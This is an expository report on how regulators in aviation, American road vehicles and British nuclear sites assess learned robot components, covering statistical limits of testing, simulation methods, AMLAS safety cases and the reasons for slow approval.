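| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Predicting 300 new stops, each to within 20 centimetres, would meet the warehouse carrier's confidence requirement. For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of runs. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten robots working round the clock would complete in under two weeks.

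Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes about three billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340,000 years to log those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would need 34 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two engineers at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), long before anyone proposed to certify a learned policy. They also ruled out two apparent ways around it. One was to track how quickly testers find and fix faults, and to extrapolate from the trend. They showed that these reliability growth models still need far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low.

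The other was redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together far more rarely, provided their failures are independent. But experiments had found that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as verifying the original claim.

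The guarded robot described earlier has one emergency in 100 hours, and its monitor fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies. An assessor can measure the first rate on the robot and confirm the second with 30,000 staged emergencies, which is far less work than running the robot for three million hours without an emergency that the monitor misses. But tests on that scale can't show that the two failures are independent, so engineers have to argue for independence from the design.

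Butler and Finelli's result also helps explain why DO-178C requires a disciplined process instead of a failure rate. Testing never showed that conventional flight software met a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour either. The FAA's preference for measurement is therefore most convincing at the lower assurance levels. At level A, a learned model would need evidence besides testing, and it lacks the readable code and long service record of conventional software.

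### Ways to manage with fewer trials

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, told the same panel as Ford that certification can't keep up with technology while it depends on physical tests. Damush had seen engineers at Iris Automation fly more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other traffic. Flying another 17,000 as tests, without a failure, would show that the failure rate is below about one in 5,700 encounters. A cluster of computers could simulate 17,000 encounters overnight.

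The rule of three then bounds the failure rate in the simulator, however, and the real rate may be different. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a careful way to combine the two. They run a policy many times in simulation, and for a small number of cases they run it on the robot as well. The matched cases reveal the simulator's bias, which they subtract:

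estimated real success = success in all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the matched cases

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 matched cases, the simulated robot succeeds 44 times and the real one 40 times, a gap of 8 percentage points, so the estimated success rate for the real robot is 82%. The margin of error depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree from case to case. Badithela and colleagues used this method on policies that handle objects and needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for a similar margin. That would cut a laboratory's 50 trials to about 40, which is useful but far short of the factor of a million between 3,000 hours and three billion.

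Importance sampling saves more runs when engineers know what makes a failure likely. Suppose low sun dazzles a delivery robot's camera in one run out of 1,000, and the robot fails in a tenth of those runs and in no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no failures. If the engineers instead simulate 1,000 runs with low sun in half of them, they see about 50 failures. Low sun is 500 times as common in these runs as in real life, so they count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. This gives 0.1 failures per 1,000 runs, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would take about 10,000 runs to produce a single failure.

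The method depends on two facts from outside the test. Engineers have to know that low sun matters, since a danger they haven't thought of will turn up no more often than before. They also have to know how common low sun is. If they believe it affects one run in 10,000 when the true figure is one in 1,000, their estimate will be ten times too low.

Sequential testing saves effort by letting the assessor stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Checking the results after every run and stopping when they look good would normally be cheating, because even a poor policy has lucky streaks. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, accounts for those streaks. After each run, the assessor compares how probable the results so far would be for a good policy and for a bad one.

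Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable, a rate of 6% is not, and the assessor tolerates a 5% risk of deciding wrongly in either case. A fixed plan requires 127 runs with no more than three failures. Under the sequential test, 57 runs without a failure are enough to accept the policy, and two failures in the first 14 runs are enough to reject it. A single failure raises the number of successful runs required for acceptance by 35. The sequential test saves the most runs when the policy is clearly bad. For a very good policy and a very strict limit, the number of runs required is still about three divided by the failure rate the test has to rule out.

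No number of real or simulated runs covers the cases between those tested. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore went back to proof for networks like those in the ACAS Xu study. Even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters in that system's earlier tests had been free of failures, the true failure rate could still have been two per million. Julian used verification tools to bound the networks' advice and then calculated every way an encounter could unfold, so the proof covers whole sequences of decisions. The networks passed as long as the aircraft kept within assumed limits on how they move, but some encounters became potentially unsafe when those limits were looser. Such a proof is possible because a few numbers can describe two aircraft in open sky, which is seldom true of a robot in a kitchen.

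### After an update or a move

Each run without a failure is evidence about only one set of weights. When a developer retrains a policy, even to fix a single fault, the new weights can change what the robot does in situations unrelated to the fault, so the old runs no longer bound the failure rate. If a fleet of 100 robots works day and night and receives a new policy every month, each version collects 72,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one failure in 24,000 hours if none occur. After ten years the fleet has run for more than eight million hours, but the evidence for any one version still shows only that its rate is below one failure in 24,000 hours.

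AVSI, the industry research institute that studied machine learning before the standards committee did, had already asked how much retraining a change of sensor or network structure requires. The FAA recognises in its roadmap that having to assure each version limits how often a developer can release one. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation would like periodic updates without full recertification, but he told the panel that regulators and industry still have to define how that would work, according to Evans.

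A change of site can do as much harm, even if the policy stays the same. If the delivery robot moves to a city where low sun affects one run in 20, its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200. The earlier trials measured the failure rate correctly, but only for the original site. The FAA would handle such a change through its programme for monitoring aircraft in service, as it does for conventional systems.

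Defenders of measurement have reasonable answers to much of this. A developer can store the simulated tests and rerun them on every new version, which is far quicker than reviewing a new training process. Results sorted by condition are also easier to apply to a new place than a single total. A team that has measured failure rates separately in low sun and in normal light can work out the rate for the new city from the city's weather records, provided the city has no conditions that the team never tested. Retraining is a problem under a process standard too, since the developer has to repeat much of the work on data and verification.

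Many robots also don't need to meet aviation's strictest figure. The FAA accepts lower levels of safety for drones than for airliners, and suggests that level D may be appropriate for small uncrewed aircraft even when a failure could lead to loss of control. A company with 20 drones, each flying five hours a day, could show within a month that its failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a million hours, it would have to fly them for 82 years without a failure or an update, so only large fleets, such as driverless taxis, can hope to collect that evidence in service.

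## Argue a safety case for the whole system and keep watching it in service

No drone company can fly for 82 years to collect evidence, and proofs, monitors and training records also leave gaps. Advocates of safety cases conclude that a developer needs several kinds of evidence and must argue in writing that together they show the robot is safe enough for a specific job in a specific place. The assessor judges the argument as well as the evidence.

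A University of York research programme on assuring autonomy has done much to adapt this idea to learned components. In the university's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022), Simon Smith, a fellow of the programme, describes a move from trying to specify and test every behaviour to "continually assessing evidence and risk".

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a warehouse robot is acceptably safe around the people who work there. Nobody can check such a broad claim directly, so the developer splits it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses three: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. For a warehouse robot with a learned driving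 policy and a laser scanner that can stop it, an invented and much shortened case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways this robot could hurt someone here | Hazard analysis of the site | A new walkway that opened after the analysis |
| The scanner stops the robot in time | Timed stops with the heaviest load | A wet floor that lengthens the stop |
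| The policy seldom drives at people | 3,000 trial runs without a near miss | Trials in which nobody knelt |
| All this stays true in service | Brake tests, a log of stops, control of updates | A log that nobody reads |

The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a near miss suggest a rate below one in 1,000, but only if the trials resembled the robot's real work. The developer has to write down that condition and defend it. The last column contains what *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) calls "argument defeaters". The templates, which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for a British defence laboratory, use them to review and strengthen a case.

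### AMLAS on a pedestrian detector

York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), produces the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues followed all six stages of AMLAS for the emergency brake of a simulated car. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. The car's radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, and a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as it can. A written rule controls the brake, so the system uses learned perception but not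 a learned policy.

In the first stage, the team sets the scope. It starts from what the whole vehicle must do, which is to brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian, and asks how the learned component could cause harm. Borg and colleagues identified two ways. The network could miss a pedestrian, who might well die, although the driver could still brake. It could also make the vehicle brake for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also kill, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

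In the second stage, engineers turn these hazards into requirements they can measure on a model. Once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, the network's miss rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres, and its false alarms must not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 metres. The camera takes ten images a second, so one miss matters little, but several in a row delay braking. Another requirement therefore covers sequences of five images. Under AMLAS, engineers also set requirements for robustness, such as recognising people in any pose.

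In the third step, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. As in aviation's process, the team prepares separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep their examples hidden from the developers. Borg and colleagues generated all their images in a simulator and used images of children only in the verification set.

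During the fourth stage, training, the developers log their main choices and the reasons for them. In the fifth, people independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data or prove properties of it. The test for the emergency brake used 208,884 images.

In the sixth stage, the developer puts the model into the vehicle. The developer has to predict how the model will go wrong and design the rest of the system to cope. The system must also check in service that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the case assumes daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to a driver when it gets too dark. Borg and colleagues staged 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. The car started braking at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car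 travelling at 16 metres per second.

### What the tables of a finished case reveal

The network on its own raised too many false alarms, so the team had added a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. These are the results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit used in the tests | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
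| False alarms within 80 m, as a share of images | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement, and they published their data and full argument for outsiders to examine. The filter removed most of the false alarms, but it multiplied the misses within 50 metres by almost 18. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of men. A requirement that averages over all pedestrians can't reveal that a filter rejects mostly men. With the filter on, the system also missed 226 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians, or 22%.

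The sequence requirement has a different fault in that its test is less strict than the requirement. The list of requirements allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test tables allow 3%. The finished system had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but failed the requirement as written.

AMLAS also leaves others to set the acceptable level of risk and to argue that the test environment is like the real one. Without that argument, the results of a detector trained and tested in the same simulator can't be assumed to hold on a real road. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using their system in a real vehicle. Their demonstration covered only simulated country roads, but it still needed all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

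### Adapting the method to a learned policy

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, adapts it to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The second stage changes because engineers usually can't tell whether a single action is safe. Whether a left turn is dangerous depends on what the robot does next, so they have to judge whole sequences of actions. The requirements for the policy then overlap with those for the robot, and if the policy has complete control, they are the same. In the third stage, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of the three sets of data. The four questions about data apply mainly to the simulator, which has to reproduce the robot's real dynamics, cover the places where the robot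 will work and supply the same inputs as the real sensors. The training also has to revisit situations that the policy would otherwise seldom meet.

Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It has to arrive in at least 60% of missions, a target better suited to a teaching example than to a product. Still, the adaptation gives developers a way to organise evidence about reinforcement learning, which aviation's draft standard for machine learning excludes.

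### A mock case for a robot in a glovebox

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them, so operators already write safety cases. ONR had worked with the verification hubs on principles for autonomous robots. In 2023 it ran a regulatory sandbox on AI with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste. Their final report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes two proposals, and Adelard wrote mock safety cases for them.

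One system would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. The other would run robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed container in which technicians now handle highly radioactive material by hand. The participants considered two versions of the glovebox. In the first, a person would steer the arms while the AI pushed back against dangerous movements. In the second, the AI would carry out whole tasks while a person supervised from a distance.

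The glovebox is the closest either of ONR's trials came to a learned policy, and the participants would not rely on the AI for safety. They judged it impossible at the time to quantify an AI component's reliability. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they advised operators to assume a failure probability of 1 for the component and design everything else accordingly. For autonomous operation, the main change would be a container strong enough to withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. A conventional system could also confirm each movement separately.

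They recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification. They thought it unlikely that anyone could justify a deep, continuously learning system for a safety-related operation. An operator that moves a model to a new job should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that these findings came from two examples and are not formal regulatory positions.

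### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste

The second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR published its report in April. Four operators brought examples, which ONR grouped into two applications. Both used frozen models, trained by supervised learning, to interpret images.

In the first, a network would examine radiographs of welds and sort them into cleared and defective. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. Finding 29 defects out of 29 would show this. A radiographer would review every film the network flagged as having a serious defect, but only a sample of the cleared ones. Any defects the network missed would be among the cleared films, so if the sample were one film in ten, nine of every ten missed defects would escape review.

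The waste application had two networks. One would estimate how runny sludge is from how drops of it deform, so that an operator can decide how far to fill a container. Its developers had not yet created the training data. The other would pick out particular items of waste for sorting. It detects about 80% of them so far, while the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. A gamma detector without any AI would check the items the network picks out, but ONR mentions no similar check on those it misses.

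ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with the existing rules. But that finding rests on limited information and isn't a formal position, and ONR says that each system's safety will depend on its detailed design. ONR went further in its announcement, saying the project had "demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely". Four proposals discussed in workshops can't demonstrate that. Neither trial approved any system for use or cleared a learned policy to control a robot, and the second didn't cover one.

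NCC Group, Adelard's parent company, is more pessimistic about the learned component in research that ONR commissioned alongside the trial. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains that British nuclear operators justify computer-based systems by showing that the developer worked to a high standard throughout and by commissioning independent checks of the result. For a trained model, good development practice is still unsettled and may not remove faults, and the independent checks often amount to black-box testing. NCC Group therefore recommends examining the whole system, including the people in it, before the AI component.

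In its summary of the research, ONR says nobody has yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it also reports signs that good system design may make some applications demonstrably safe, so its position has changed slightly since 2023.

### UL 4600 and cars without drivers

Trained networks already help drive vehicles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. The older automotive standard ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but it covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and largely assumes a human driver. Under UL 4600, the developer must argue that the vehicle is safe when no driver can step in. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, in areas from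 machine learning to maintenance, but it does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

UL 4600 also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements, many of them taken in service, that can show a claim in the safety case is false. York's guidance covers only the learned component and is intended for use alongside system-level standards.

A safety case has a different legal role on American roads than on a British nuclear site. Car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. The federal regulator does not approve a safety case before a driverless car goes into service, but it investigates crashes and can order recalls. States can also require their own permits, as California does. After a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the operator's permits and the company recalled its vehicles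 to change the software.

Fleets produce a lot of that evidence. The American operator Waymo announced in July 2025 that its vehicles had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Crashes with injuries are far more common, so a fleet can show a difference in those much sooner.

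However, the comparison has to be fair. Taxis that work in a few mapped cities don't drive on the same roads or in the same weather as the average driver, and police records leave out many minor crashes between human drivers. The total also spans many versions of the software.

### Who checks the argument?

Critics object that a developer writes a safety case to persuade. The definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt even requires a "compelling" case, and a developer who has to produce one may collect only the evidence that supports it. The emergency brake example shows how easily problems can get through even when developers act in good faith. The team that wrote the paper formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, but the reviewers came from the team's own organisations.

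Defeaters help because they make the developer look for reasons the case might be wrong, but independent review is stronger. A reviewer with no stake in the emergency brake can find the mismatch between 1% and 3% in a few minutes if the developer shares the test tables. Companies often treat such data as confidential, and ONR expects intellectual property to make it difficult for operators to get evidence from suppliers. A regulator whose approval is legally required can insist on seeing the data.

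A harder objection is that nobody knows how much confidence to place in a finished case. Suppose it depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The assessor also has no sound way to arrive at the 95%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes stating claims as probabilities and breaking down a target for the whole system into figures for its learned parts. The participants in ONR's first trial feared that such numbers would encourage the wrong behaviour. Their alternative was to assume that the AI fails, which needs no such figure. This is suitably cautious for a glovebox, but it gives a developer no credit for halving a network's error rate.

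Assessors also need skills that many of them lack. ONR reports that the nuclear industry has few people who can judge an AI supplier's work, and ONR is training its own inspectors. The same experts also appear in several roles. Adelard wrote the defence templates and the 2023 mock cases, and its parent company produced the 2026 research. York wrote AMLAS and was a partner in the second trial, where participants learned about the method. This overlap is probably unavoidable in a young field, but it means few people are in a position to challenge the method itself.

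### Evidence after the robot enters service

Defenders of safety cases accept that a case may be wrong at first, and they want the developer to find out quickly if it is. Suppose the case for a fleet of warehouse robots assumes two emergency stops per 1,000 hours, and the fleet records eight in its first 1,000. If the assumption were true, the chance of seeing eight or more would be about one in 900. The operator should slow the robots down and look for the cause, even though nobody has been hurt. An indicator like this works only for events that the robots can record, and a robot that fails to detect a kneeling person but happens not to hit them may log nothing.

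Releasing a system in stages limits the damage it can do while evidence is gathered. The participants in ONR's first trial suggested starting with a system that only advises, then letting it make decisions that people check, and giving it more authority as experience grows. In 2026 ONR added that operators can begin with strict controls and relax those that prove unnecessary. The advisory stage suits a network that reads radiographs, because experts can compare its answers with their own. An assessor learns less from this stage about a learned policy, because a policy that only advises never has to deal with the results of its own actions, including the situations its mistakes would create.

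Updates are the hardest part of this arrangement. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to repeat the deployment stage for every new version. ONR wants a "proportionate impact assessment" to decide how much to check again, since not every change needs complete revalidation. That assessment works for a new camera mount but is much harder for retrained weights because, as NCC Group points out, nobody can predict the effect of a change in any but the simplest models. The developer can rerun the stored tests and send the new version to a few robots first, but if the tests never included a kneeling person, the new version will first encounter one in service.

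## Was the delay technical, institutional or justified?

In early December 2026, aviation still had no published standard for learned components, and the safety standard for robots that must balance was about a year and a half away. British nuclear sites had few active uses for AI. Meanwhile, trained networks were driving taxis in American cities without a human driver.

There are four main explanations for the delay: nobody had good enough evidence, the institutions were slow, few operators asked for approval, or certifiers were right to wait. They overlap, but they predict different patterns across industries, so comparing aircraft, cars and nuclear sites helps to tell them apart.

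### No theory of how learned models fail

Engineers use a fault model, an understanding of how something fails, to decide what to check when they certify it. Repeated loading makes metal crack, so testers load a bolt repeatedly and inspectors look for cracks. In ordinary software the faults lie in the logic, so reviewers trace it. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that learned models have no comparable theory that engineers can use to decide what to test and control. Their report summarises a week of discussion in April 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The participants included engineers from Bosch, Waymo and Joby Aviation, university researchers, and staff from NASA and the US National Transportation Safety Board.

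This problem is more basic than the lost trace from requirement to code. Suppose a standard required developers to record the order in which they used images to train a network. Nobody could say whether the rule reduced the number of kneeling people the network failed to detect, so an auditor who confirmed that a developer had followed it would learn little about safety. Some checks have an obvious purpose, such as keeping the test images separate from the training images. For the rest, the seminar's participants wanted a validated theory of which parts of training to control and why. They concluded that until one exists, developers should use learned models only where the consequences of failure are acceptable, and should treat those uses as opportunities to learn.

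Part of the technical obstacle has little to do with learning. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the views of an IEEE Robotics and Automation Society working group. It notes that people expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable", which is very hard to write down as requirements for a machine. For example, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it can't decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. An engineer who writes the vehicle's rules by hand has to answer the same question.

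The technical explanation would be wrong if learned components had stayed out of service even after developers produced evidence that specialists accepted as sufficient. No developer has produced such evidence above level D. The explanation is already weak at level D, because Dmitriev and colleagues found that a learned system could meet the existing standards there. Something else must explain why learned functions remain rare even at that level.

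The Dagstuhl participants were also too pessimistic about one technical question. They agreed that formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. By 2025, however, verification tools were proving or disproving precise properties of networks with millions of weights, though usually for small regions of input.

### Committees and cultures of proof

Standards bodies usually write down what has already worked. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe standards as based on best practice and operational history. A committee on learned components therefore needs experience before it can write the standard, but many developers want the standard before they build anything that could provide that experience.

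Commercial interests make this harder. The seminar's participants noted that companies treat their training data as a competitive advantage, so outsiders struggle to judge how well a model performs. They had also seen engineers and corporate representatives pursue conflicting aims on standards committees, and they considered some of the many standards for autonomous vehicles poor. In aviation, publication of ED-324 was repeatedly delayed. The British hubs had fixed-term funding, which suits a research project better than an effort to change an industry's rules, since that can take a decade or more.

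The specialists' training may have mattered too. Fisher and Dennis, who led much of the hubs' work on readable rules, wrote the "grand challenges" paper with Leahy and others. The paper calls AI "somewhat orthogonal" to the verification of autonomous systems and leaves it to other researchers, although it also says that verifying decisions made by opaque AI is an unsolved problem. A short paper has to limit its scope, and this one cites existing work on verifying AI. But by 2024 many developers were training the behaviour that the group wanted to verify. Treating AI as a separate subject let specialists in robot verification continue with planners, schedulers and explicit models, where their methods worked best.

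Specialists also have to agree on what counts as proof, which can be difficult even for a conventional chip. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microprocessor that researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed in the 1980s for safety-critical systems. They announced a mathematical proof that its circuits matched its specification. The proof was meant to connect four descriptions of the chip, from an abstract specification down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge checked the first link by computer, in more than a million steps of inference. Cohn completed over seven million steps of a further proof before concluding that finishing it would take much more work.

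Two reviewers working for NASA accepted only the first link as a formal proof and described the chip as "intensively simulated and informally checked". In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed parts of the technology, sued the ministry, alleging that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Nobody found a fault in the chip during the dispute, and the company went into liquidation before a judge could rule on what counts as a proof.

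MacKenzie concluded that engineers need to understand which arguments count as proofs, for whom and in what circumstances. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), MacKenzie added that verification specialists should resist commercial and regulatory pressure to claim certainty.

Learned policies make it harder for assessors to agree on what evidence to require. A verification researcher may want a theorem, the FAA a measured error rate, EASA a record of the data and training, and a nuclear inspector a written argument. Each has good reasons, but a developer who collects one kind of evidence can't assume that the next assessor will accept it.

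The history of software proof also suggests how long acceptance can take. According to a 2002 *American Scientist* review of MacKenzie's later book *Mechanizing Proof*, computer scientists campaigned for mathematical proof of programs in the 1960s, but engineers still seldom attempted it for large programs four decades later. Software researcher Alex Groce thinks De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's well-known attack on the idea probably contributed to a "proof winter" in funding. Aviation's supplement on formal methods appeared only in 2011. By comparison, seven years of work on a machine learning standard is not especially long.

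There are two reasons to doubt that slow committees were the main cause. First, UL published its safety-case standard for autonomous products in 2020, so a standards body could act quickly when it asked for a safety argument instead of prescribing a method. Second, the FAA and EASA can each approve a product without waiting for an industry committee, and although they disagree about which evidence is best, both started with functions whose failure would do little harm. The institutional explanation would look much stronger if either agency had approved learned components for dangerous functions while the committee was still debating.

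### Few operators asked

Regulators learn what evidence to ask for by examining real proposals. For much of this period, operators of nuclear robots proposed remote control, and the system in the best-known aviation project only advised a pilot. Neither gave regulators much reason to decide how to judge a learned policy that moves a machine by itself.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), the funding proposal for its second AI trial, helps explain why operators held back. At robotics workshops in 2021 and 2024, operators named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier. They were mainly concerned about managing projects. If a manager can't predict how long approval will take, a familiar machine is less likely to delay the project, even if a new one would be safer for workers. The regulator then sees few applications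 and can't offer a more predictable process.

The regulator therefore proposed to explore a way of rating how ready an AI application is for regulatory assessment. Its suggested criteria include how well people understand the system's possible failures, whether independent safeguards exist, and whether anyone has experience of the system in other industries or in a mock-up without radioactive material. A rating would not replace the assessment of the safety case, but a manager could use it to judge early whether an idea was worth pursuing.

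Customers can be reluctant to adopt a product even when the evidence for it is unusually good. The VIPER microprocessor had undergone far more mathematical scrutiny than its competitors, but potential users preferred familiar ones whose bugs they already knew. VIPER was also too slow and simple for many jobs. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and one civil system, for railway crossings in Australia, had adopted it.

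If many serious applicants had sought approval and none had received it, that would be evidence against weak demand as the cause of the delay. European aviation comes closest to this, with several applicants but no approved system in EASA's September 2026 summary of its work. In the nuclear industry, low demand is hard to explain by a lack of benefits, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation cites an estimate that better characterisation of waste alone could save several hundred million pounds. The demand explanation fits humanoid robots better, since work on their main safety standard began only in 2025, as companies were preparing to sell them in large numbers.

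### Waiting for experience

Perhaps certifiers were right to wait. Downer (2017) makes the best argument for this in *The Aviation Paradox*, which is about how regulators can know that a new airliner is safe enough. Officially, they test its parts and combine the results in a model of the whole aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* reflects this account by describing quantitative demonstration of reliability as the key to approval.

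Downer argues that tests and models cannot support claims as extreme as one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. For example, the FAA requires engine makers to fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine, and experts still dispute what species, number and speed of birds the test should use. A tiny doubt about whether a test is realistic hardly matters for most products, but it can undermine a claim of such extreme reliability.

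And yet airliners have been about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer's explanation is that regulators mostly rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They check that a new design differs little from its predecessors and expect it to perform about as well. Three things make this possible:

- Thousands of similar aircraft fly for many hours a day, which reveals rare faults.
- Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so old experience still applies.
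- Investigators find the causes of accidents, and engineers correct them.

Two crashes of the de Havilland Comet in the 1950s revealed that stress was building up at the corners of its square windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. When manufacturers did adopt something new, such as electronic flight controls or composite materials, air forces had usually been using it for decades.

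Concorde is Downer's main counterexample. It broke with earlier designs in its wings, materials, speed and altitude, and only 14 aircraft entered service. It flew for 24 years before its first fatal crash, in 2000, but made only about 50,000 flights in total. By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights.

Downer's argument about aircraft and nuclear reactors applies even more strongly to learned policies, which have little service experience in dangerous functions. Developers retrain them often and adopt new kinds of network every few years, so the experience they gain soon goes out of date. When a policy fails, investigators may not find a specific design flaw to correct, such as an aircraft's square windows. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) applies Downer's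 work to AI in aviation and draws on interviews with ten experts. One regulator worried that new versions would arrive before anyone had time to assess the last one's real-life performance. Another compared a learned component to a light bulb, whose average life an engineer can look up. The comparison leaves out that the bulb's maker has tested many near-identical bulbs.

On this view, restricting learned components to low-risk functions is how aviation has always gained the experience it needs. But if experience applies only to similar designs, as Downer argues, ten good years with a network that suggests cruising altitudes would be little evidence that a learned policy can land a drone safely. Regulators would need a series of small steps, each similar enough to the last for the earlier safety record to apply.

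In the conventional view, as Hayes and Skogstad describe it, strict certification and redundancy deserve more credit. If that is right, a developer could earn approval through good engineering without waiting for decades of service. Concorde's record of one crash in 50,000 flights cannot settle the dispute by itself, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in two million.

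Caution also has drawbacks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects AI to speed up the clean-up of old facilities and reduce workers' exposure to radiation, so each year of waiting leaves people doing work that a machine might do more safely. If careful tracking showed that these avoidable harms exceeded the likely harm from the robots, waiting would not be justified.

Caution about safety doesn't fully justify the delay. Operators told the regulator that they avoided new technology because approval was unpredictable, and caution doesn't justify unpredictable approval. A regulator can be right to refuse a learned policy for a dangerous job and still be late in explaining what evidence would change the decision.

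### The same technology under three sets of rules

The same kinds of neural network are available for aircraft, American cars and British nuclear sites, but under their rules, different people decide whether to put a system into service.

| Sector | Who decides before use | How far learned systems have got |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The authority approves the product | Mainly advice and other low-risk functions |
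| US road vehicles | The maker certifies its own vehicle, though a state may require a permit | Taxis without drivers |
| British nuclear sites | The operator makes a safety case, and the regulator can withhold permission | Few active uses; the latest trial covered the analysis of data and images, not the control of robots |

The lack of evidence and the approval rules together explain the differences between sectors in the table better than the technology alone. A purely technical obstacle should have held back all three sectors equally, but car makers got further without solving the problem. Troubitsyna and colleagues found no broadly accepted numerical measure of safety for learned driving systems, and no agreement on how safe is safe enough. When evidence is missing, an aircraft component stays out of service, whereas a car can stay on the road until a regulator finds grounds to remove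 it.

The nuclear case is hard to reconcile with the institutional explanation. Under Britain's goal-setting nuclear law, an operator doesn't have to wait for an international committee to agree on a standard for machine learning. If slow committees were the main cause of the delay, nuclear sites should be ahead of aircraft, but they appear to be no further along.

Differences in demand fit the contrast between cars and nuclear sites well. A company can deploy thousands of driverless taxis and save a driver's wages on each, while a nuclear site may need only one robot of a given kind. Lack of demand fits aviation less well, since several companies had applied to use learned components.

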